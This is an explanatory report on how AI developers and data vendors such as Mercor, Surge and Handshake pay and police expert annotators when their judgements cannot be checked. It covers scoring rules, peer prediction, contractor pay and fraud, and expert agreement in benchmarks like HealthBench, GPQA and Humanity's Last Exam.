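# Paying experts to supervise AI when their answers cannot be checked

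## What are experts paid for when nobody can check their answers?

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, mathematicians, programmers and other specialists to write and grade material for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then use expert judgement to train it further so that its answers are correct and useful, a stage they call post-training. A computer program can tell good answers from bad ones for some tasks, but many others have no answer key, and the developer has only the expert's word. The developer wants careful, honest judgement but receives a click, a score or a paragraph of comment, which someone who barely looked at the question can also supply.

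### How judgement gets into a model

The simplest contribution is a demonstration. The expert writes the answer the model should have given, and the developer trains the model to imitate it.

A preference label takes less writing. The expert reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out the usual next step. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. Under the standard formula, for answers with scores r₁ and r₂,

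P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

so equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that about 73% of people prefer the first answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, put the number of human judgements behind such reward models in the millions, and they found that the raters' habits come along with their judgement. A reward model built on the choices of ordinary users favoured concrete, usable output even where it contained small inaccuracies.

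A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth points, for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a test of AI models' medical answers. The survey calls the cost of such work prohibitive, which is why many researchers now have models draft the criteria. Once a rubric exists, a judge model (a language model instructed to grade) can apply it to any number of answers without the expert.

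Mehta and Chen (2026) show the current arrangement in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained an open NVIDIA model on five sets of tasks from their employer, Surge AI, which sells expert-written data. Hidden software tests graded the coding tasks, and a judge model graded the other four sets by comparing the output with an expert's rubric or an expert's own answer. Two of the sets used the reward (c + 0.5a)/1.5, where c is the share of criteria that the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten earns 0.6 instead of 1, so one badly written criterion can remove two-fifths of a perfect answer's reward. When AI agents audited the rubrics of a Surge AI benchmark on document reading, they judged 49 criteria broken. The trained model's score rose from 24.2% to 31.0% after those were removed and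 27 more were graded under clearer instructions.

Formal mathematics does not need experts to grade proofs. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, takes solutions only as files in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step of a proof. A problem counts as solved only if two independent checking programs accept the file, and no model or person grades the argument. People still have to make sure the formal statement is the right one, and a problem goes back for review if the programs accept a proof of the opposite answer.

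AI graders can wrongly credit ordinary written proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an AI system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, just above the gold-medal line. The system's own AI graders and a separate jury of models had both credited its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official human graders gave each proof one point.

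*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a checkable answer as a special case of rubric grading, with a single criterion that the output match the known solution. As criteria multiply and become less exact, the reward depends heavily on the quality of the grader, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, and also on whoever wrote the criteria.

### Five reasons for a missing answer key

"Nobody can check" lumps together at least five situations, and a payment rule that works in one can be useless or harmful in another.

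Sometimes the answer arrives only years later. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, gives long-term forecasts as an example. If the wait is a few months, the buyer can pay the expert once the outcome is known, using a proper scoring rule. Such a rule pays for a stated probability, and the expected payment is highest when the expert states their real belief. If the wait is decades, the buyer needs something to score against now, usually other people's forecasts. Lehmann also describes cases where the outcome itself makes the payment worthless. An adviser who can collect a fee only if the firm survives the quarter does best to report zero risk of bankruptcy. Waiting for the outcome is often impractical for training, even where it works for payment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating AI safety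 research, notes that a business strategy eventually makes money or fails to, but such results are slow and scarce, and so awkward to train on.

In other cases the buyer could check the answer, but checking is expensive. Repeating a study, for example, costs far more than asking someone whether it would hold up. According to the Center for Open Science, the SCORE programme evaluated 3,900 research claims with 865 collaborators between 2019 and 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one of the programme's papers, covers attempts to replicate 274 claims. Proper scoring rules still work when only some answers are checked, as Lehmann explains in a footnote. If the buyer checks an item with probability q and pays the score only after a check, the expert's expected pay is q times what it would be if checking were certain, so the same answer maximises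 both. But the incentive weakens as checks become rarer, so the buyer has to raise the stakes. With a one-in-twenty chance of a check, a $100 prize is worth $5 on average. The same principle applies when the buyer combines bonuses with spot checks, which are careful re-examinations of a small random share of the work.

Some work can be checked only by fellow specialists, so the buyer has to make sure that they are careful and honest too. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics whose solutions had not been published. They recruited 30 referees from names suggested by the problems' authors, and at least two referees judged each of the 39 proofs. The problem authors' own solutions were of limited help, because some of the AI proofs took a different route. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports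 that a third batch, in October 2026, again needed thirty experts. Peer prediction is designed for this situation and pays a person according to how their report relates statistically to other people's reports. One version, correlated agreement, rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts agreement across different items. Whether work needs specialist checkers can also depend on its format, since a proof checker could have settled correctness if the systems had submitted Lean files.

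Experts may also dispute the standard itself. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental-health messages, using the same rubric and instructions. The three agreed poorly. Interviews suggested that one put safety first, another focused on whether the reply would keep the person engaged, and the third on cultural context. Each view was coherent, but an average of the three ratings matches none of them. Such averages could still shape a model, since Jafari and colleagues cite evidence that around 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt one to a specialist task. Paying for agreement would be a mistake here, because it would reward psychiatrists for imitating a colleague's standard. The buyer has to pick one standard or collect the ratings under each standard separately. If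 the experts care which standard wins, the buyer also needs a strategyproof way of combining their reports, meaning that nobody can pull the result towards their own wishes by misreporting.

Finally, the answer may be a matter of preference. Sodhi and colleagues studied a reward model trained on people's judgments of which of two web pages looked better. Liu and colleagues observe that such questions typically have no true label, because annotators may legitimately differ. A buyer can still check whether annotators looked at the pages, and Liu and colleagues propose testing whether each person's answers are consistent with one another and tying bonuses to the result. Real tasks are seldom purely matters of preference, though. Anyone can check whether a web page's buttons work, for example, but the reward model scored an attractive page with broken buttons higher.

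### Ability, effort and honesty

A paid report can be wrong because the expert could not tell what the right answer was, did not look, or looked and then reported something other than what they found.

Lack of effort is the easiest problem to understand and perhaps the hardest to detect. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. Take a pair of answers on which 90% of careful people would choose the first. An annotator who is careful 70% of the time chooses it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The buyer sees one label and can't tell honest dissent from a coin flip. Lehmann shows that under a flat fee, a person who cares only about money will not look at the item if looking takes any effort. Many people care about other things too, but a quick look may be worth very little on expert material. The First Proof referees kept finding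 AI proofs that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps.

Payment itself can give an expert a motive to be dishonest, as with the adviser on bankruptcy. An expert may also want the model to favour a particular treatment or company. Abouzaid and colleagues took precautions unrelated to pay. They used animal names to hide which AI systems were which, and they asked the people who wrote the problems to take no work from AI companies between March and September 2026.

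Payment rules directly affect effort and honesty. They cannot quickly give a general practitioner a neurosurgeon's knowledge, but they can change who applies for the work and who stays. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, tested this idea, among others, at the Safelite Glass Corporation, which had switched its workers to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44%, through both extra effort and changes in the workforce. This comparison makes performance pay look better suited to expert annotation than it is, because good judgements cannot be counted as finished pieces of work can.

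### The flaw-review example

A small example makes the payment rules easier to compare. A buyer has a pile of AI-written reports, of which 10% are seriously flawed, and hires experts to read them. A careful expert flags 80% of the flawed reports and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. In a pile of 1,000 the numbers come out like this:

| | Expert flags | Expert passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
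| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The expert flags 170 of the 1,000 reports, or 17%. Of those 170, 80 are flawed, so a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 80/170, or about 47%. A pass lowers the chance from 10% to 20/830, or about 2.4%.

The 10% is the expert's prior, which is what they believe before opening the report. Their signal is what they privately conclude after reading it, here "flag" or "pass". The difficulty is that the verdict they send to the buyer may differ from their signal. Many payment rules assume a common prior, meaning that all the experts start with the same beliefs about how signals are distributed. Lehmann warns that in published data people often start with very different beliefs.

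Suppose the buyer did have an answer key and paid a dollar for every correct verdict. A careful expert who reports each signal faithfully would earn $890 on the pile, while someone who passes everything unread would earn $900. This scheme would reward the careful expert for suppressing every flag, because even when the expert finds signs of a flaw, "sound" is the correct verdict 53% of the time.

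A payment rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each person's best choice, given what the others are assumed to do. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is best whatever the others do, at least for an expert who cares about average pay and not about risk. Under peer prediction, honesty is best if the others are honest too. Economists call such a situation an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. A game can have several equilibria. If two experts earn money whenever their verdicts match, and both approve everything without reading it, neither gains by starting to read. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and it requires no work from the experts.

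The example also assumes that the experts' errors are independent given the truth. Of the 80 flawed reports that one expert flags, a second careful expert flags 64, or 80%, the same share as for any other flawed reports. Two experts who consult each other, or the same chatbot, break this assumption. The First Proof organisers seem to have had a similar worry, since they let referees ask one another mathematical questions for clarification only and told them to reach their own judgements.

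## How do AI companies buy and police expert judgement today?

The buyer in the flaw-review example hires the experts directly. AI developers often use an intermediary instead, a company that recruits experts, assigns them tasks and sells their work. The experts are freelance contractors and may never learn which developer uses their judgements. The intermediary usually pays them and checks what they submit.

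### Laboratories, intermediaries and contractors

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Their rivals include Scale AI, in which Meta owns a stake, and Handshake AI, an offshoot of a website that helps students find their first job. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, said on a podcast in August 2026 that the AI business had grown from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year, according to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The student business, which is more than ten years old, brings in just over $200 million a year.

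Totals like these include money that goes to the experts. Handshake pays out 60–70% of its AI revenue and keeps about $300 million. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July 2026 that revenue had passed $2 billion a year, but The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* points out that this was gross billing, of which contractors received 60–70%. The figure was also annualised from recent billing. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to a financial document seen by the news site The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026).

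Surge AI grew without outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, put its annual revenue above $1 billion in July 2025, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives $1.4 billion for all of 2025. Surge's reported valuations, from $15 billion to $30 billion, come from accounts of talks with investors. The Next Web values Scale AI at around $29 billion. Mercor's valuation is firmer because investors have bought in at that price. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced that the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026.

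Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but only about 30,000 professionals use the platform each week, by the company's count, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long feature on a Chinese news site. If Mercor paid two-thirds of its first-half revenue to 30,000 people a week for 26 weeks, each received an average of about $525 a week, or a little over five hours' pay at $100 an hour. The revenue and user figures may come from different months, but they suggest that most contractors either work part-time or earn much less than the rates in the headlines.

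The intermediaries depend on a handful of buyers. Model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子, and the company hopes to bring that share below a third by 2030. Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work) was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. That would cut the contractors' share of revenue from about two-thirds to 44% at most. Hourly pay would not have to fall, since Mercor expects part of the change to come from selling a different mix of products.

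### What the work pays

The widest public source of prices is AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertised pay from the platforms' job boards. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For each field it works out every platform's median rate, and the highest and lowest of those medians are far apart:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Ratio | Platforms compared |
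|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 | 18 |

Some of the spread in advertised pay reflects where the platforms recruit. For law, medicine and finance roles combined, the best-paying platform worldwide advertises 25 times the rate of the worst-paying one. Among roles open to US residents, the ratio is 12.5 ($300 at Surge AI against $24 at Volga Partners). For a typical kind of work open to US residents, it is 4.35. In mathematics and science, for example, micro1 advertises a median of $90, Handshake AI $75 and Invisible $37. Differences between jobs probably explain some of the remaining gap, since medicine can include both nurses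 and neurosurgeons.

The highest rates go to narrow specialisms. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the going rate for specialists in November at $100 an hour or more. Foody gives the example of poets, some of whom Mercor pays $150 an hour, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Conversations with Tyler). He explains that a poet teaches the model once and the model then uses the lesson with billions of users.

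All of these are advertised rates or the firms' own statements, and a contractor's earnings also depend on how much work there is. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also spent eight unpaid hours waiting would earn $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. The survey covered data workers in general, including people who rate search results, so it is a poor guide to what a surgeon earns. But a surgeon could also have unpaid waiting time, which an advertised rate does not show.

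### One task from interview to acceptance

凤凰网 reports on Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost that work to AI. The firm Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting from $45 an hour and sent her to Mercor's website, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her CV. Mercor offered her a job a few weeks later and required her to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

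Several hundred people were already working in the project's chat channel. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Foody compares this kind of work to a professor writing a rubric for student essays.

Other workers then reviewed Katya's rubrics. Internal documents from OpenAI projects, obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), describe this stage. The reviewers are also contractors, and their duties include catching colleagues who have used a chatbot. After review, the rubric goes to a judge model. 虎嗅网 reports that Handshake is developing its own automated grader, Gandalf, so that it needs fewer people.

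According to the careers website Built In, Mercor pays experts by the hour or by the task, with weekly bonuses for top performers on some projects. With hourly pay, a doctor who needs an hour to check one dosage doesn't lose money by taking that time, but a doctor who spends the hour distracted with the document open earns just as much. Built In also reports that Mercor guarantees payment for legitimate logged time, so the company needs a way to decide which time is legitimate. This is presumably what the monitoring software is for.

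Paying per item rewards speed. Suppose the buyer in the flaw-review example pays $50 a report and a careful reading takes half an hour. A careful expert earns $100 an hour, while someone who glances at each report for three minutes and passes it earns $1,000. Review may not expose the difference, since someone who passes every report unread is right about as often as someone who reads carefully.

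A bonus adds to the pressure to work fast if the platform measures performance by the number of accepted tasks, and favours work that looks thorough to reviewers if it uses their ratings. A prize for the top few makes colleagues compete, which discourages them from sharing answers but also from sharing good advice.

None of these payments depends on how well a rubric works in use. A later audit found the broken criteria in Surge AI's benchmark, presumably after whoever wrote them had been paid. Foody's reason for paying poets well, that a model passes on what they teach it to every user, applies to their mistakes too.

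### Chatbot answers and deliberate sabotage

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, and two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. These are the impressions of a few anonymous workers, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. They also leave out anyone who edited a chatbot's answer well enough to avoid being caught.

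A careless guess adds noise to the buyer's data. An answer copied from a chatbot is worse in one respect, because it adds a model's existing opinions under a human expert's name. If several contractors use the same chatbot, their answers will also agree and appear to confirm one another.

Reviewers have to spot AI-written work by eye. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, and also forbid reviewers from using AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion, and they judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. They are not allowed to tell a suspect what raised suspicion, because that would make later cheating easier to hide. This makes it hard for an honest contractor who writes quickly or uses many dashes to answer the charge. Statistical tests can instead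 check for suspicious agreement across many items, without judging anyone's style.

Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes experts immediately after confirming misuse.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one, in order to damage the model, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. For preference labels, that doubt is reasonable. If a hundred raters each choose the better answer 90% of the time and one of them starts choosing at random, the share of correct labels falls by 0.4 percentage points. If that rater instead reverses every judgement, it falls by 0.8 points.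 But a rubric may have only one author, with no other raters to limit the damage.

### Diverted bonuses and false identities

Several former employees alleged to Forbes that the manager of Mercor's projects for Anthropic recruited his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses (*Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, April 2026). A former employee quoted in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* said that one project required doctoral-level computer science and that the father did most of the work. If so, Anthropic may still have received competent work.

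Mercor's payment methods made the alleged fraud easier. According to the same former employee, its payroll system could not make daily payments, so the manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as "special bonuses". Two of Forbes' sources said the scheme was discovered in late December 2025, after it emerged that contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor had billed Anthropic. No review of the work seems to have been involved in the discovery.

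Mercor dismissed the manager, who declined to comment to either publication. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Forbes that the company had recovered the money and no customer had lost any. She told Gazetteer SF that the founders had not known about the Venmo payments, which the former employee called an open secret among early staff. Anthropic also declined to comment, and Forbes' sources said it had been unaware of the incident.

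A bonus that one manager can award at will is open to this kind of abuse however good the experts are. A fixed formula would leave the manager less discretion, though someone would still have to confirm that the people on the payroll exist and did the work. Mercor employees also told Forbes they suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks. Identity checks matter a good deal in this business, since buyers pay for qualifications partly because they cannot judge the answers.

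### The data breach

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2 April 2026). An extortion group called Lapsus$ said it had taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Hagberg said that Mercor had acted promptly to contain the breach and that outside investigators were looking into it.

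Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, and 茄子, citing Wired, wrote in late July that the work had not resumed. Gazetteer SF counted at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach. Mercor called the impact "very limited", and Foody has pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed and that revenue has doubled since, according to The Next Web.

Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen files might include customers' datasets. Such a leak would harm quality control as well as privacy. Many buyers test annotators by mixing golden questions, whose answers the buyer treats as known, into ordinary work. Once those answers circulate, a contractor can pass the test without being careful about the rest of the work.

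### Sudden closures and pay cuts

Katya was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when her first project stopped, two days after she joined. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor soon offered her another job, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users. The briefing was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Because the first job had ended so abruptly, she took the second and worked until she could no longer stay awake. Work done while tired is hard to tell from careful work, and both earn the same hourly rate.

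Cancellations also affect much larger groups. On 11 November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project called Musen was ending because its scope had changed. According to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), it then offered them work on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of 24%. Mercor said Nova would give them more stable earnings and steadier access to work. Someone who gets enough extra hours at $16 could earn more overall, but Katya's experience shows why contractors might doubt a promise of steady hours.

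### How these conditions affect effort and honesty

A high hourly rate can encourage care even when the buyer seldom catches carelessness, because the expert has a good job to lose, but this only works if the job is likely to last. Suppose a reputation for careful work earns an expert an extra $100 a week for as long as a project runs. If the project has a 90% chance of surviving each week, the expert can expect nine more weeks, so the reputation is worth $900. If the chance is 50%, the expert can expect one more week, and the reputation is worth $100. An expert who cares only about money has no reason to make an extra effort that costs more than the reputation is worth.

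Intermediaries could fix much of this by letting experts carry a good record from one project to the next. Mercor offered Katya new work within days, but 凤凰网 does not link the offer to the quality of her earlier work. Until experts can see that good work leads to more work, they will mainly see the platform's five million registered experts as a sign of how easily it can replace them.

Secrecy has a mixed effect. Katya's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and did not explain what the project was for. An expert in that position can't tell which mistakes would matter most, and may find it hard to care. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they felt "no joy in the work" and no sense of contributing to society. But an expert who doesn't know whose model they are training will find it harder to favour or sabotage a particular company. A buyer could keep its name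 secret and still explain what the judgements are for, which would keep most of that protection and give the expert some reason to take care.

Monitoring software can measure time spent working more easily than thought. It can record that a document was open for forty minutes, but an expert who spotted a subtle flaw and one who was daydreaming may leave the same record. Speed is also ambiguous, because a specialist who has seen a hundred similar cases may finish quickly, and a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer can wait before submitting it.

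Time targets can lower the quality of the work. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the data workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A strict target gives hourly work the main drawback of piecework, because anyone who stops to check a doubtful point falls behind. These answers come from workers with an obvious interest in looser targets, but developers share that interest if the alternative is training a reward model on hasty judgements.

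### No sign of scoring rules in use

There is no public evidence that any AI laboratory or data vendor pays its experts by peer prediction or a proper scoring rule. Published accounts describe hourly pay, per-task pay and bonuses. Some firm may have tried either method privately, since Cox's sources were not allowed to speak to the press and pay formulas are easy to keep confidential.

Review by other contractors comes closest to peer prediction. If a reviewer's rating decides a bonus, one person's pay depends on another person's report, as in peer prediction. But the reviewer reads the first expert's work before judging it and can approve it without checking it, while peer prediction compares reports made separately. Separate reports are expensive. At the $180 an hour that Handshake AI advertises for medicine, a half-hour reading costs $90 with one doctor and $180 with two, not counting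 the intermediary's share.

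## How often do experts agree, and what does their agreement show?

Having a second expert judge the same work doubles the cost, but it shows the buyer how often the two agree. Researchers often report the rate of agreement as evidence that the judgements are sound. This can be misleading, because experts sometimes agree by luck or because they made the same mistake.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose two careful experts separately read all 1,000 reports in the flaw-review example:

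| | Second expert flags | Second expert passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 73 | 97 | 170 |
| First expert passes | 97 | 733 | 830 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

They agree on 806 reports, or 80.6%. But if each of them flagged 17% of the reports at random, both would flag 0.17² = 2.9% and both would pass 0.83² = 68.9%, so they would still agree on 71.8%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

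κ = (0.806 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. The agreement between these two careful experts would rate only as "fair", the level below moderate. The second reading is still useful, because reports flagged by both experts are flawed 88% of the time, compared with 47% for reports with a single flag.

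Raw agreement can be high even when one expert is careless. If the second expert passes every report unread, the pair agree on 83% of the reports, more than two careful experts do, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, falls to zero.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the experts. If half the reports were flawed, the same two experts' agreement would fall to 75%, but their kappa would rise to 0.49. When nearly every item gets the same rating, a few disagreements can change kappa greatly. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. They gave identical ratings between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging, and the paper describes kappa as "unstable" on such data.

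### Physicians, professionals and other specialists

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read an AI reply to a medical conversation and decided whether it met a particular criterion. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, almost all of which had two graders. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, on a rough calculation that treats every case as a pair.

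Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh or careless physicians do not explain the disagreement. Physicians disagreed about as often when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4% of cases) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%), but they disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. A buyer would therefore do better to fill gaps in the questions than to dismiss outlying physicians, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

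Specialists disagreed long before anyone paid them to grade AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for borderline cases.

OpenAI's GDPval covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked people in each occupation to compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by human professionals and some by AI models. A comparison took more than an hour on average. A grader's score H was 1 for preferring the AI's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders was

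1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie set against a preference counted as half agreement. The average was 71%. Two graders tossing coins would reach 50%. An automated grader agreed with the humans 66% of the time. When other experts took a second look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings said the AI's version was in fact the better one.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because their scores were ordered. That is a weak reason, since weighted versions of kappa give partial credit for near misses. The omission matters because agreement was highest for the weakest models. They explain that poor work is easier to tell from a professional's, which is surely part of the reason. But GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time,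 ignoring ties. Under either explanation, high agreement on a weak model's work does not indicate how well the same experts will agree on a stronger model's.

Other studies from 2026 mostly report kappas between 0.4 and 0.7. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging the answers of five models agreed 80% to 89% of the time, but the average kappas were 0.56 to 0.66. The gap between percent agreement and kappa was widest for two small models that got most questions wrong. The physicians agreed far less about how difficult the questions were.

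Raters can still disagree after training together. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts scored conversations for skill at resolving conflicts and managing projects, and reached kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 even after several rounds of calibration. The same pair of raters can also agree closely on one quality and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, two experts' agreement was 0.80 on how far a reply soothed the user but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view, though the second estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64).

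### GPQA: bonuses that depended on other people's answers

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field answered it and suggested improvements. The writer revised the question, and a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it with full access to the web. The writer earned bonuses when the specialists answered correctly and when the outsiders failed, and the people answering earned bonuses for correct answers.

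An answer counted as correct if it matched the writer's own, because there was no other key. A writer whose answer was wrong or ambiguous could therefore expect to lose money, since competent specialists would tend to choose a different one. The writer's two bonuses also offset each other's weaknesses, because rewarding only the specialists' success would have encouraged easy questions, and rewarding only the outsiders' failure would have encouraged wrong answer keys.

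The specialists answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders answered 34% correctly, despite taking an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among four options would give 25%. The 65% measures how often the specialists agreed with the question's writer, so it can be corrected for chance like the other agreement rates. This gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.53, close to the kappas for physicians.

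A stricter subset, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions, roughly those on which the specialists agreed with the writer and most outsiders failed. This filter removes many bad questions, but not those on which the writer and both specialists made the same mistake. Peer prediction has the same limitation because it also scores people against one another.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used different incentives for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A question reached human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed it. The reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

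A question with a wrong answer key easily passes the first of these tests, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Under GPQA's rules, the writer of such a question would probably have lost a bonus, but here the only safeguard was a hurried reviewer.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and its own software. About 29% had answers that conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element is probably a solid.

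The organisers then ran their own check and found that experts disputed 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across all subjects. Counting an answer as disputed when only one expert dissented would have raised the 18% to 25%. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how many dissenters each required. The stricter requirement may not be better, since Phan and colleagues found that a lone reviewer sometimes knew the decisive fact.

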